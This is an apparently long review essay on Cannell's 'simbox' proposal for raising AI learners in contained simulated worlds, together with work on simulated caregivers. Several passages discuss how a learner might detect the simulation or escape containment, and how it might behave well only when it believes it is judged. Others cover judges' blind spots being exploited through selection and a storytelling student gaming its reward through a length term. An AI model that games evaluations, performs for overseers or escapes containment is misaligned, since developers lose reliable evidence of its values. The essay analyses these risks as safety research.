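If every action has one certain result, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the learner can bring about. A learner locked in a cell where nothing it does changes anything has log₂ 1 = 0 bits of empowerment. One that can walk into any of four rooms has log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and a key to four more rooms raises that to 3. Death reduces it to zero. Tools, knowledge, money and allies all raise it, so a learner that seeks empowerment picks up things useful for almost any goal it might have later.

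A learner that never wanted anything else would be dangerous. Cannell points out that an animal driven purely by empowerment would pile up food and power and rarely spend any of it on raising young. Evolution had to temper the drive with love and empathy, and he proposes to do the same in four steps. The learner begins by seeking empowerment for itself. It learns to predict the agents around it, which requires working out what they want. An innate signal then connects its picture of their interests to its own motivation, and by adulthood their interests have taken over. Cannell avoids exact mathematics here, but the plan amounts to something like

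U = (1 − α) · E_self + α · Σ wᵢ Ûᵢ.

U is what the learner tries to maximize. Ûᵢ is its estimate of how well agent i is doing, and wᵢ is the weight it gives that agent. Cannell would give more weight to agents who are altruistic. α starts at 0 and should be close to 1 by the end of childhood. If it rises too early, the learner stops exploring before it understands anyone, and if it rises too late, developers get a powerful and selfish adult. Cannell expects altruism scores to go up and down along the way, and he wouldn't discard a design because its children were selfish.

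People want many different things, so estimating each Ûᵢ in detail would be hard. Cannell suggests that the learner could instead aim to increase other agents' empowerment, since someone with more options can usually get more of what she wants, whatever that is. Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues trained agents on a similar idea in simple environments in 2021, but those agents did not have to find other people's interests inside a complex model they had learned themselves.

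But people sometimes want fewer options. Gopnik switched off her internet connection to get her column written, and a helper devoted to her empowerment might have switched it back on. Peter McCluskey, an investor and blogger who reviewed the essay in *Blog post review*, is willing to believe that empowerment accounts for more than 95% of human activity, but he doubts that an AI maximizing what it regards as his empowerment would be helping him.

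### How an innate signal finds its target

The formula doesn't show the hardest part of the plan. Critics of innate drives have long said that a capable learner will come to understand what other people want, and Cannell agrees that this happens without special design. But somebody has to connect that knowledge to the learner's motivation, and a developer can't do so in advance because the learner's model of other people doesn't exist at birth and could form anywhere among billions of connections.

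Cannell thinks evolution solved this with what he calls correlation-guided proxy matching. Babies are born with a crude face detector that responds to little more than a smiley-face pattern. With experience, another part of the brain develops a far better representation of faces. The detector and the learned representation tend to be active at the same moments, and that correlation lets the brain find the learned representation and connect the innate circuitry to it. The innate circuitry then benefits from everything the baby goes on to learn about faces.

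Concern for others could work the same way. Innate circuits respond to smiles, tone of voice and pupil size, and the child's learned representation of how someone feels is active at the same time. Once the two have connected, the child can be upset just by imagining a friend's grief.

The innate signal can be very inaccurate, as long as it matches its target better than it matches anything else. Suppose that in early childhood a smile detector has a correlation of 0.6 with the learner's representation of a happy parent and 0.3 with its representation of a brightly lit room. The detector will connect to the representation of the happy parent. But if a simulated parent smiles all day and disappears when the lights go out, the smile varies perfectly with the lighting and not at all with the parent's mood, and the learner may grow up caring about bright rooms.

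Cannell says that the match has to happen during a critical window, and that it depends on early experience staying close to what the innate circuit is set up for. His example of failure is imprinting, in which a young bird can attach itself to the wrong species. The whooping cranes' handlers wore costumes to prevent this. Cannell suspects that people who get angry at objects show a milder version of the same error.

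In a simbox, developers write both the innate signal and the parents, so they can make the two match. They could lose that match when they use the design for a learner among real people, who smile when they are embarrassed and go quiet when they are furious. A shortcut that Cannell recommends may make this problem worse. He would train some early agents in a simulated world, find the circuit that represents other agents' interests, trim it down, and install it in later learners as their innate signal, instead of imitating every cue that human instincts use. The circuit would be much better than a smiley-face detector at recognizing the inhabitants of that simulated world. Whether it would also recognize a human being's interests is a sim-to-real question about the learner's instincts, which developers could not settle by observing good conduct inside the simbox.

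### Magic, religion and the end of the world

Cannell describes simboxes at three levels of richness. The simplest is a text adventure run by a language model. Each agent types commands, including things to say to the other agents, and the model replies with a description of what that agent perceives. A richer simbox would resemble the block-building game Minecraft. The richest would look as real as the world in *The Matrix*, though usually with a fantasy setting.

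Cannell thinks the exact physics hardly matters, because an intelligent agent learns whatever regularities its world has. False physics ruined what the robot gripper with a friction coefficient of 100 learned, but a robot takes its learned policy into the real world, whereas a simbox passes on only a design. A design that produces generous adults under one set of physical laws might well do so under another. This is more plausible for gravity than for social life, because the smile detector could work in a world where stones float, but not in one where parents' faces don't show how they feel.

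The agents would live at a primitive level of technology and have no words for computers or simulations, so Cannell thinks they would be far less able than we are to suspect that their world is simulated. An agent raised in a cartoon would see our world as a strange rendering, no more obviously real than its own. Intelligence alone would not be enough for them to escape, he argues, just as a genius born in a village in 400 BCE might have become Plato but would more likely have become a farmer.

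Information would flow only out of the simulation. Panels of people would watch the agents, read their thoughts and score their altruism, and AI helpers trained on those scores would judge more cases. Cannell argues that the agents cannot learn to please the judges because they never find out their scores. That holds within one agent's lifetime, but developers keep the designs that score well, so the scores still shape the agents over many rounds. If the judges have a blind spot, this selection will favour designs that exploit it, even though no agent knows the judges exist.

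Magic would replace technology in these worlds. Cannell wants to know how inventive a design is as well as how kind, and working out a magic system is a hard problem that agents have practical reasons to solve. With magic, a world could also reach its equivalent of nuclear weapons quickly, without any agent first building a computer.

Religion worries Cannell more than escape. If agents believe that a god will reward good conduct after death, selfish agents have a reason to behave well, and the test can't tell them from kind ones. Suppose half of all designs produce caring adults, who always help a rival in danger. A selfish adult who expects judgement helps 90% of the time, and a selfish adult who expects none helps 10% of the time. After seeing one rescue, developers should put the probability that the rescuer cares at

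- 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.45) ≈ 53% if the agents expect judgement,
- 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 91% if they do not.

The same arithmetic applies to an agent that suspects it is in a simulation and that its makers are watching, so they learn almost nothing from the rescue.

Cannell would therefore give his worlds belief systems in which nobody judges kindness. An afterlife is acceptable if everyone gets the same one, or if entry depends on something unrelated to kindness, as in the Aztec paradise he mentions for people killed by lightning or drowning. He admits that human societies have repeatedly drifted towards belief in divine judgement, but finds some hope in Confucianism and the Greek philosophers. McCluskey thinks this worry shows that Cannell overestimates how closely AI will resemble people, and that religions with divine judgement need larger populations than a simbox could support.

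The last test comes when one agent has gained power over everyone else. A final piece of magic lets the winner either give up its own life to bring all the other agents back and give them lasting power, or rule forever without them. Cannell would also ask the losers to judge the winners. Developers could copy the losers out of several worlds, show them what each winner had done, and let them choose where to live again. If many of a winner's former rivals chose its world, that would be good evidence in its favour. The test judges what an agent does after taking power, and Cannell noted in a reply to McCluskey that conquest itself would not count against it, since a kind agent might take over to stop a cruel one.

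### Realism against containment

McCluskey likes the idea of simboxes more than he expected to. He had been pessimistic about containing an AGI, but the essay persuaded him that researchers could probably do it if they made it their top priority. He worries about what happens when they trade containment off against other aims, chiefly realism. A world that resembles ours is a better test, but it also makes it easier for the learner to understand or escape its surroundings.

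McCluskey's example is mind uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer. An AI that loved humans might offer to upload them, and McCluskey would want to know whether it would wait until he was satisfied that the copy was really him. An easy test of kindness wouldn't show this. Cannell agreed that this was a good question and said later simboxes might include something analogous, but that this would be difficult in a world where computers are impossible. Simboxes exclude computers to keep the agents from learning that their world is simulated.

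The size of the world creates a similar dilemma. If resources look scarce, McCluskey argues, the learner may be less ambitious than it would be in our universe, and so look safer than it is. If they look vast, it may try to build a planet-sized computer, which the simulation will fail to provide. Cannell answered that his worlds would keep mind and matter separate, so that nothing an agent built could think. This avoids the problem of the planet-sized computer, but it also means that no agent is ever tempted to make itself smarter by building more hardware.

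McCluskey's biggest concern is computing power. Cannell expects the simulation to work out only what the agents are looking at, as video games do, so the computing power needed would depend on the number of agents rather than the size of the world. McCluskey replies that the number of agents is the problem, because a village may be enough to expose a psychopath, but developers would need a much bigger society to see how an agent treats foreigners. Cannell thinks a large population would need little extra computing power, because developers would train many agents in parallel anyway. He estimates that 1,000 graphics processors could run between 100 and 1,000 agents at human speed if the agents shared most of their memories and skills. But that much sharing may not suit developers who are testing different instincts, because they want agents that differ. The search for the right instincts could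 also be long, since evolution may have taken half a billion years to find the ones behind human altruism.

Cannell expects early AGI to run at roughly human speed but to gain experience about 100 times faster than that by having many copies learn at once. Twenty years of experience would then take about 73 days. Because each copy would run at roughly human speed, a human actor could hold a normal conversation with it, so time would be less of a problem than it is for Byrnes's much faster learner. However, a hundred copies would need a hundred actors. Cannell allows for people to guide the first agents as avatars, but he is wary of human players because they bring motives of their own.

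McCluskey also doubts that apparent success would show that a learner is truly altruistic. Human altruism is partly a wish to look good, and a design that copies the human mechanism may copy that wish too. Byrnes wants his learner to have such a wish, in the form of Approval Reward, but McCluskey fears that it would lead an AI to manipulate people into believing it had made the right choices for them. Overall, he expects simboxes to fail by default, because the computing makes them uncompetitive or because developers release a learner after too little testing. Computing may become cheap enough to remove the first problem, but that would not show how a learner behaves in situations the simbox has to leave out.

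### Leaving the simulation

Byrnes has sketched three ways to get from a simulated childhood to the real world. In each, a baby grows up in the simulation and becomes, as far as anyone can tell, a nice adult.

Developers could then switch off the simulated agent and use the same design for a new baby with a robot body in the real world. This is close to Cannell's own plan. The new learner would have real parents and face real consequences, but a robot that lives among people grows up at their pace, so the time saved by simulation is lost. There is also the risk that one early critic of simboxes feared most, that the same code would produce a decent agent inside the simulation and a dangerous one outside it.

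Cannell replied to that critic by proposing to vary the tests. He would put a design among many kinds of agents with different values, so that it succeeds only if it can find out what a stranger wants and help. This is domain randomization applied to people, with real humans as one more variation. Randomized caregivers might teach the learner to ignore other people's reactions, but this method need not, because the inhabitants' reactions would reliably express their wishes even as those wishes varied. Somebody would still have to think of the ways in which people differ, and Cannell would draw on the imagination of the film and games industries for that.

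Byrnes's second idea is to tell the grown learner that its world was a simulation and open a portal to the real one. The learner brings its values with it, so nothing has to develop twice. Byrnes notes that the simulation might have to resemble reality closely for the learner's beliefs and preferences to carry over. In the other schemes, he isn't sure that realistic 3D physics would add anything to a simple 2D world. Cannell's remark about cartoons points to another problem with the portal, since a learner that could barely accept our world as real might not accept us as people either. It would also have just discovered that everyone who raised it had deceived it.

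The third possibility is to raise a second learner of the same design, tell it from the start that it lives in a simulation, and introduce the portal when it is older. This gives up the secrecy that made the first test informative, but it lets developers compare the two learners. If the informed learner behaved much better than the uninformed one, developers would have reason to think that it was performing for them. If both behaved alike, the design's good conduct would not depend on ignorance of the simulation. The informed learner would also not have to discover the truth as an adult, which makes this the closest of the three schemes to how parents treat children who are old enough to ask.

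All of these schemes depend on who or what the learner was kind to in the simulation. Byrnes asks whether trained actors could play the inhabitants, and what developers would learn if game characters did instead, since game characters are very different from people. He imagines a learner without language that stops such characters from walking off a cliff. He thinks this might show something about the learner's design, but far less than developers need to know.

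A learner's treatment of a game character would reveal more in a simbox than in an ordinary game. People who shoot game characters can still be gentle with their families, because they know the characters aren't real. A learner that takes its world for real believes the character is a person, so its behavior shows how it treats someone it believes to be a person. But the character can test only for concern about the interests it has. A learner could protect a simple interest, such as not falling off cliffs, without any idea that people also mind being lied to, pitied or managed. Kindness can also be too general. Cannell's critic pointed out that a simple animatronic robot gives him a strong impression of being alive, and that an AGI devoted to empowering such robots would be making a mistake.

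A reader of McCluskey's blog took the point further. He argued that the test is useless unless the other agents have humanlike minds, and that nobody will be able to simulate such minds without first uploading people. Language models have weakened this objection but not removed it, because they can now play characters who take offence, hold grudges and change the subject. A real mother who says she is fine may be exhausted, so a child can be wrong about her. When a language model plays a mother who says she is fine, there may be no fact about how she really feels for the learner to get right, unless someone has written one into her part.

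### Learners that have read the internet

Cannell wrote his proposal for the brain-like learners he expected developers to build, which could start from nothing in a world without books. In 2022 he thought that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, were unlikely to reach AGI in their form at the time. But the leading systems of 2026 are language models, and they start by learning from internet text. That text covers computers, simulations, *The Matrix* and AI safety tests, and probably simboxes.

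Cannell's own essay rules out testing AIs that have absorbed much of the internet in this way, because they would be hard to contain and their awareness would spoil the test. Developers cannot hide the concept of a simulation from such an AI. They can only try to make a particular simulation convincing, and the AI may still mistake a test for reality or, as some AI agents did in 2026, treat real computer systems as part of a test.

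A developer could instead train a model on text that never mentions modern technology, but this would require an enormous amount of such text. McCluskey asks how much fiction security-minded authors would have to write to fill many rich simboxes if nearly all human literature has to be excluded. Even the simplest simbox, a text adventure narrated by a language model, could leak information, because the narrator was trained on internet text. A single description of a sunset as looking computer-generated could lead an agent living as a medieval villager to suspect that its world is simulated.

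If developers can't keep the simulation secret, they are left with Byrnes's informed learner, which knows about simulations from the start. Its good behaviour in any one test is weak evidence, for the same reason the believer's rescue was. Developers would need to find out why it behaved well, by examining its internal workings or by looking for cases where it believed nobody would ever check. The simbox can still give such a learner practice in living with others, but it no longer gives developers the clear result Cannell designed it to produce.

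### Generated worlds in 2026

The richest simbox in Cannell's scheme needs software that can produce a lifelike world on demand. World models now do something like this by generating video frame by frame in response to what a player or an AI agent does, so the player seems to move through a place that nobody built. In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced Genie 3, which turns a written description into a world that responds in real time at 24 frames per second. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, report that these worlds stay consistent for a few minutes and that the model's visual memory reaches back about one minute. The team let an AI agent called SIMA pursue goals in these worlds, and Genie 3 simulated the results of its actions without being told the goals.

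Its successor, Genie 4, adds live sound and editing, and Google AI Ultra subscribers gained access in November 2026, according to Rivas and Kumar's (2026) *Genie 4 is now available*. Characters in its worlds can talk to the player and to each other. But Google DeepMind reports in *Genie 4* that a session still lasts only a few minutes and that objects can change or drift during it. As with Genie 3, the company lists interactions among users, several independent agents and a shared environment as an unsolved research problem.

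Other teams have made worlds that last much longer. This is difficult because each frame depends on earlier ones, so small errors build up until textures smear and walls bend. In June 2026 the survey *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026) still described coherence over hours as a critical open problem. A month later, *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* (2026) reported more than an hour of continuous generation without loss of quality. *Alaya-EVOKE* (2026) reached two hours by storing the layout of the world outside the video generator, and *LongForcing* (2026) sampled interactive runs of up to 24 hours, whereas a twenty-year childhood lasts about 7,300 days.

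Even if the picture stays sharp for a day, things that break in the world may not stay broken. If a learner smashes a vase in a world with one minute of visual memory, leaves the room and comes back after two, it may find the vase whole. This would not necessarily reveal that the world was simulated, since a learner that had never known anything else would take self-mending vases for granted. But it would teach the learner a harmful lesson about consequences, that damage goes away if you stop looking at it.

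Adding a second inhabitant makes consistency harder, because what each inhabitant sees has to agree with what the other sees as well as with the past. *Solaris* (2026) generates matching views for several players in Minecraft, and *Gamma-World* (2026) handles two or four players who move, mine, fight and build. *MultiGen* (2026) gives each player a separate copy of the model, and all the copies read and update one shared record. Players can therefore be added without slowing the game, although *MultiGen* trained and tested this on a single map. *WorldCast* (2026) takes a similar approach, with a record of the players' positions and attributes and the appearance of the scenery. That record doesn't include other things a caregiver would have to remember, such as that the child lied to her yesterday.

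The results so far are poor. *MultiWorldBench* (2026) tests whether separately controlled views show one shared, lasting Minecraft world, using 495 test cases covering ten abilities. Gamma-World averaged 21.39 and Solaris 20.88, compared with 10.06 for a version of Solaris that generates each player's view separately. The ordinary Minecraft engine, a conventional program that keeps track of every block, scored 91.69.

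That last figure suggests that a developer who wanted a simbox now should build the world in a conventional game engine instead of generating it. Such an engine already provides the middle level of richness that Cannell described, where a broken wall stays broken for everyone until somebody repairs it. Language models could play the inhabitants. The world could run for as long as the developers liked, but there would still be doubts about the parents.

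## Simulated parents built so far: replayed bodies and language-model teachers

A game engine can keep a simulated world consistent, but a child in that world also needs a caregiver. Researchers have built several partial caregivers, mostly to study how infants develop or to train small language models on less text. One has arms to hold an infant but can't react to it, while others answer every sentence but have no body.

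### A caregiver on replay

Software for studying infant development usually simulates a baby alone. *Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver* (Vaculinova and Hoffmann, 2026) adds an adult to one such program, the Multi-Modal Infant Model (MIMo). MIMo's simulated infant has a body made of simple rigid shapes, cameras for eyes, and about three thousand touch sensors, which are densest on the hands and feet. The caregiver is made of similar shapes in the proportions of an average woman, and researchers can resize her to match a particular person.

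The simulated caregiver repeats the movements of an actor who wore a motion-capture suit while holding and stroking a newborn-sized doll. The team recorded eight scenes of up to 40 seconds each. In some, the actor swayed with the doll held close, and in others she held it out to face her, rested it on her shoulder or stroked its back. The doll had only three markers, all on its head, so the simulated infant has almost no recorded movement to follow. Gravity and the caregiver's arms move its limp body.

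The program records what the infant would feel and see. It classifies each touch as coming from the caregiver, the infant's own body or the surroundings, and counts touches per minute in 50 regions of the body, including the parts of the back that a video camera can't see during a hug. The eye cameras show how much of the infant's view the caregiver fills. To check the touch data, the team covered an actor's upper body in paint and photographed where it rubbed off on the doll. The simulation found most of the same areas but largely missed the head, partly because it represents the head as a rigid sphere, which is a poor model.

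This caregiver cannot respond to the infant. She strokes its back at the same moment in every replay, so her touch would not be contingent on the infant's behavior even if it could cry. This is useful to Vaculinova and Hoffmann because they can change one thing at a time. When they replayed the same movements with the body of a two-month-old, the caregiver touched its torso more and its legs less, because the bigger infant no longer nestled in her arms. A real mother would shift her grip to hold the bigger infant, so they could not run the same comparison with her.

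A learner that could move might still get something from such a caregiver. Mason's monkeys benefited from their motor-driven mothers because they had to work to hold on. MIMo's infant makes no such effort in these scenes. Its hands touch its own body about as often as a real baby's do, but mostly where the caregiver's arms happen to press them, whereas real babies explore. Vaculinova and Hoffmann propose later versions in which infant and caregiver both move on their own and react to each other. A developer could then give the infant a crude innate drive by training it to keep the caregiver's face in view while avoiding uncomfortable pressure.

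### A robot that asks for things

Lemhaouri, Cohen and Cañamero (2022), in *The Role of the Caregiver's Responsiveness in Affect-Grounded Language Learning*, gave a simulated robot something to want from its caregiver. The robot has three needs, hunger, thirst and curiosity, and ten meaningless words such as "maba" and "waba", made from syllables that eight-month-olds often babble. Each need grows over time, and its pull on the robot also depends on what the robot can see:

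m = d + d · s.

Here d is how far the need is from its ideal level, and s is how strongly the robot perceives an object that would satisfy it. A thirst of 0.4 has a pull of 0.4 when no drink is in sight and 0.8 when one is in full view (s = 1).

When one need outweighs the others, the robot says a word, which is random at first. The caregiver doesn't know which need prompted the word and hands over an object. If the object satisfies the need, the robot raises its antennae and receives a reward of +1, which makes it more likely to use that word for that need again. If not, it lowers its antennae and receives a reward of −1. After about 75 exchanges, the two had a working vocabulary. In one example, "maba" had come to mean hunger, "waba" thirst and "babe" curiosity.

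To remove contingency, the team had the caregiver choose objects at random, ignoring both the word and the robot's reaction. If there are three objects, a random choice is right a third of the time whatever the robot says, so every word has the same expected reward:

⅓ · (+1) + ⅔ · (−1) = −⅓.

The robot then has no reason to prefer one word to another. The team also tested timing by varying whether the caregiver considered how the robot's needs had been building up before she guessed. Learning was faster and steadier when her responses depended on both the robot's words and timing.

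This agrees with the studies of infants, but the design makes the result on contingency almost inevitable. The robot learns only from whether it gets the right object, so a caregiver who ignores its words can't teach it any. Babies can also learn words by overhearing them, and language models can learn them by reading. But a learner can't overhear how others will respond to its own conduct, so in that respect the robot is more like a learner with Approval Reward.

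Caregivers can also adjust their standards as a learner improves. The overview *Less is More* (2025) describes an earlier simulation in which a caregiver taught an infant to point at objects. A caregiver who accepted vague pointing at first and became stricter with each success taught faster than one who was strict from the start.

Some of these robots also teach their caregivers. In a 2023 follow-up, *A Human-Robot Mutual Learning System with Affect-Grounded Language Acquisition*, the robot gives different feedback for different needs, which helps the caregiver work out what it wants. *Less is More* reports that the robot then learns its words faster. In *Arousal regulation and affective adaptation to human responsiveness by a robot*, Hiolle, Lewis and Cañamero studied a "baby" robot that changes how it asks for help depending on how responsive its human caregiver is. A learner that adapts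 to one caregiver in this way may behave differently with strangers, and a simulated childhood is supposed to prepare it for them.

*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) credits systems like that of Lemhaouri and colleagues with grounding words in the body and making language learning depend on a caregiver. However, the caregiver doesn't depend on the robot for anything, while the robot needs her to bring it a drink.

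### Language models in the part of the parent

A language model can explain to a child why it shouldn't hit people, which a caregiver who can only hand over objects can't do. *Benchmarking LLMs for Mimicking Child-Caregiver Language in Interaction* (Liu and Fourtassi, 2024) tested how closely GPT-4o and Llama 3 resemble real parents when they talk. It compared the models with 40 recorded conversations between caregivers and children aged two to five. In one test, a model answered real children's remarks one at a time. In the other, two copies of a model talked to each other, one as the parent and one as the child. The researchers ran both tests with and without first showing the model three real exchanges.

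The models came close to real parents in their choice of words and, especially after seeing examples, in the length and complexity of their sentences. They were worse at conversation. In all 16 comparisons, across different models, tests and instructions, the simulated parents' utterances were too similar in meaning to what the other speaker had just said and varied too little.

The printed samples show the difference. A real parent playing catch says "okay almost", then "try it again put your hands in like this". A parent played by GPT-4o, talking about a big red truck with a child also played by GPT-4o, asks whether it is the child's big red truck. When the child wants to drive it to the park, the parent asks whether they are driving the big red truck to the park. In a conversation without examples, the same model opened by telling a child who had said nothing that it was okay to feel upset,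 apparently about some cherries, and offering a hug.

A parent who echoes everything the child says may be too responsive. If Tronick is right that babies learn from repairing mismatches, an echo gives them nothing to repair. The real parent also corrects the child in response to an event, a missed ball, while the parent simulated by GPT-4o has only the child's words to respond to.

Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Liu and Fourtassi also used minimal instructions and did not search for better ones. Two copies talking to each other can exaggerate each other's quirks, although the same faults appeared in replies to real children. More seriously, the benchmark compares the form of the talk but does not assess whether the content was appropriate for a child. Its measures also showed no clear change in how real parents spoke as their children grew, so it can't show whether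 a model adapts its speech to a child's age.

Harlow's monkey experiments suggest that a simulated world would also need playmates. Language models simulating children captured several changes in children's speech between two and five, such as longer sentences and less repetition of what adults say. When the simulated child talked with a copy of the model, though, its sentences became too long and complex. An older and smaller model, trained on 2.6 million exchanges between children and caregivers, gave reasonable single replies as the child but became erratic and repetitive as a conversation continued.

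### Teachers for small language models

A model can sound like a parent without teaching like one. Most of the direct evidence on teaching comes from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on roughly the amount of language a child encounters. Entrants may use at most 100 million words. In 2025 the organisers added an interaction track, in which a small student model learns partly from a larger teacher model. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the teacher may correct, grade or answer the student. The student may not see the teacher's internal workings or the probabilities it gives to words, so it has to learn from what the teacher says, as a child does.

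The organisers supplied a baseline in which the student continues a passage of text and the teacher, a version of Llama 3.1, rewrites the continuation to make it more grammatical, coherent and relevant. The student then trains on the corrected passage and learns to prefer the teacher's version to its own. *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), the winning entry, used grades instead of corrections. Its student makes up a fairy tale, and the teacher gives the tale up to three points each for readability, coherence and creativity.

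Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, tried to improve contingency itself, which they define as prompt, direct and meaningful exchange. Their student model gave replies that didn't fit the conversation. Asked what it liked to do in summer, it replied "What's the matter?" and then said it was getting angry. In their method, ContingentChat, the student continues excerpts from real telephone conversations, the teacher writes a better reply, and the student is trained to prefer the teacher's version.

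| Method | Teacher's signal | Training data | Average score, with text-only score for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' example, Charpentier and colleagues | Corrected text | Up to 100 million words, read repeatedly | 37.3 (36.2) |
| Storytelling, Mayer Martins and colleagues | Grades for stories | 90 million words read ten times, then 1 million words of interaction | 37.6 (36.2) |
| ContingentChat, Salhan and colleagues | Rewritten replies | 100 million words, then telephone conversations | 30.9 (28.5) |

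The first two methods and the text-only model beside them all use GPT-2 Small. ContingentChat uses a different network and averaging method, so its scores aren't comparable with the rest. The size of its telephone corpus is unclear. Salhan and colleagues give it as 30 million words in one place and 100 million in another, while Charpentier and colleagues count about one million words in the corpus of the same name.

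These gains are small. A network with a better design, trained on text alone, scored 43.5, well ahead of any model with a teacher. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that interaction is not yet as effective as training on ordinary text, though this conclusion is preliminary because only four teams entered the interaction track.

Teaching did more for the skill it targeted. A storytelling student that had read 90 million words before it met the teacher got better grades than a student that had read 500 million words and had no teacher. One million words of interaction therefore improved its grades more than another 410 million words of reading would have. That million doesn't include the student's own practice, which was about 331,000 stories of up to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) each. The same teacher graded both the practice and the results, so the student may partly have learned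 that teacher's preferences. Its other language skills hardly changed, except that its accuracy at keeping track of objects through a text rose from 30.3% to 33.1%.

The storytelling reward shows how a learner can satisfy a teacher's scoring without learning the lesson. Apart from a term that discourages the student from drifting too far from its original self, the reward was

R = (S/9 + 0.4 · L/100) / 1.4,

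where S is the sum of the three grades and L is the length of the story in tokens. The designers added the length term as an incentive to write more. A story of full length with no merit at all earns 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29. A student that had read only 20 million words ended up in roughly that position, writing long stories that the teacher graded close to zero. Gans's daughter found the same sort of loophole with her brother's drinking water.

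ContingentChat mostly improved the student's grammar, raising its score on a standard test from 70.5% to 75.7%. When people judged ten of the resulting dialogues, they found most of them grammatical and cohesive but neither appropriate nor coherent. In a second experiment, the teacher could control the difficulty of its language. Students finished with an average of 30.7 whether their teacher went from easy to hard or from hard to easy. Gradually increasing the difficulty therefore showed no advantage over decreasing it, whereas a gradually stricter caregiver had worked well for pointing. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) argues that developmentally inspired reinforcement learning isn't enough either.

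All of these experiments measure language, not values. Even the competition's "human-likeness" score covers things like how well a model predicts people's reading times and whether it inflects invented words the way people do. A developer could use the same method but have the teacher grade stories for kindness. The student would then learn to write what its teacher grades as kind. This is close to the scoring that developers already use, and the student might find a loophole there too.

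### Responses that feel caring

Other developers have worked on emotional response directly, for robots that keep children company. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *DINOCOMPANION*, trained a model on recordings of 128 pairs of caregivers and children, with the children aged two to ten. They built it on attachment theory, which holds that a child needs someone who encourages it to explore and comforts it when it comes back upset. Annotators rated responses from 1 to 7 for how good they were and from 0 to 4 for how risky. The training then favours responses with a high value of

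preference − λ · risk, where λ = λ₀(1 + u).

Here u is the model's uncertainty, and λ₀ starts at 0.45. Suppose a playful reply has a preference of 6 and a risk of 2, while a plainer one has a preference of 5 and no risk. If the model is certain (u = 0), the playful reply scores 6 − 0.9 = 5.1, which beats the plainer reply's 5. If u = 1, the playful reply scores only 6 − 1.8 = 4.2, and the model should choose the plainer one.

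The team tested the model on ten skills, including recognising emotions, comforting a child, remembering earlier conversations, spotting signs of insecure attachment and staying in character as Harry Potter. DinoCompanion averaged 57.15%, compared with 50.57% for GPT-4o and 53.43% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On comforting children and encouraging them to explore, it scored 72.99%, not far below the 78.4% of human experts. The test grades responses against specialists' judgements. It does not measure whether a child who grew up with the robot would be more secure or kinder to others, which is the kind of question the Bucharest researchers needed more than a decade to answer.

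Children respond to chatbots as if the chatbots cared about them. Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, reviewed 35 studies published between 2022 and 2025. In 20 of them, children formed a social tie with the chatbot, treating it as a friend, a teacher or even a parent they could confide in. The chatbot's appearance mattered little, and children also treated chatbots in the form of a tree, a lagoon or an emu as social beings. The reviewers conclude that responsive conversation is enough for children to see a chatbot this way, which fits infants' interest in objects that respond to them but have no face.

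In eight of the 35 studies, children held two views of the chatbot at once. For example, they explained that people had programmed it and then asked about its favourite colour. Most of the studies were short, often a single session, and few included children under six, so they show how children react to a chatbot but very little about how it shapes them.

A response can feel caring to a child without teaching the child to care. Harlow's cloth mothers comforted infant monkeys but didn't prepare them to live with other monkeys. The Bucharest study gave weak evidence that responding to a child's distress fosters concern, at least in boys. DinoCompanion's comforting tasks come close to testing the ability to respond to distress.

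Children's reactions are also weak evidence of how an AI learner would react. Children hear warmth in a chatbot's words because they have human social instincts and usually know people who really are fond of them. A learner with neither those instincts nor those relationships would find kind words rewarding only if its innate drives or earlier training made them rewarding. A simulated parent could therefore pass every test with children and still have no effect on the learner's motives.

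Chatbots also tolerate treatment that a person would not. Jayathilake and Ma found that children often thanked chatbots and said please, but one study reported that adolescents deliberately gaslit and abused them to provoke a reaction. A friend who was treated like that might cry, retaliate or leave. A chatbot that stays patient gives the adolescent no reason to stop, and a learner whose simulated parents forgave everything could learn that cruelty has no consequences. Developers can write a parent who gets angry or walks out, but most commercial models are trained to be patient and agreeable.

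### Taking part or watching

In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) argue that a learner can't acquire values just by watching people, because empathy, trust and reciprocity come from taking part in social life. If watching were enough, the work on responsive caregivers would be largely unnecessary. Today's models train on a huge mixture of text by many authors and get their values only at the end, in a superficial layer that users can easily remove. Aydin and colleagues would rewrite the training text so that values are present from the start.

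In their scheme, everything reaches the model as the experience of a single "I". Instead of *Moby-Dick* itself, the model would read a text that begins with someone saying that today they are reading *Moby-Dick*. The "I" might learn about forestry from a kind grandfather who also talks about looking after the land. Lessons would run from simple definitions of honesty to hard cases in medicine and law. There is far too much text for people to rewrite, so an existing language model would do the rewriting, which raises the question of what else that model would pass on. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments.

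Its method doesn't fit its premise very well. The conversations with the grandfather are scripts, and the model learns to predict them word by word. The script supplies the grandchild's lines too, so the grandfather's next line is the same whatever the model would have said. The contingency is zero, as it was for the babies who saw a replay of their mothers. Calling the child "I" may well give the model a steadier character to play, but the model would still only be predicting what people say.

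Aydin and colleagues defend the scripts by arguing that a model needs basic language before it can converse. The BabyLM experiments support them. The storytelling student trained on only 20 million words gained almost nothing from its teacher, and Salhan and colleagues found that students trained on less than 100 million words struggled to keep a conversation going. This is a reason to start with scripts, but the case for having the model take part in conversation would require the developers to move on to real exchanges once the model could manage them.

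Byrnes suspects that human children, too, learn mostly by watching, and that interaction may be a useful extra. He draws on anthropological research suggesting that in most cultures adults rarely teach children deliberately, and do so mainly to keep them under control. He thinks children watch actively, choosing whom to attend to, guessing what those people will do next and practising on their own later. They also tend to adopt the values of people they admire and may do the opposite of what people they dislike do. Parents can't choose whom their child will admire, but developers might be able to choose whom an AI admires by labelling the people in a video. Byrnes calls this speculation, and he doesn't expect that anyone could leave out interaction entirely.

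The anthropological evidence supports learning by watching less than it seems to. Children who get few lessons still get responses from the people around them, who feed them, laugh at them, push them away and pick them up. The experiments with infants don't settle the matter either, since babies learned from some recordings and not from others.

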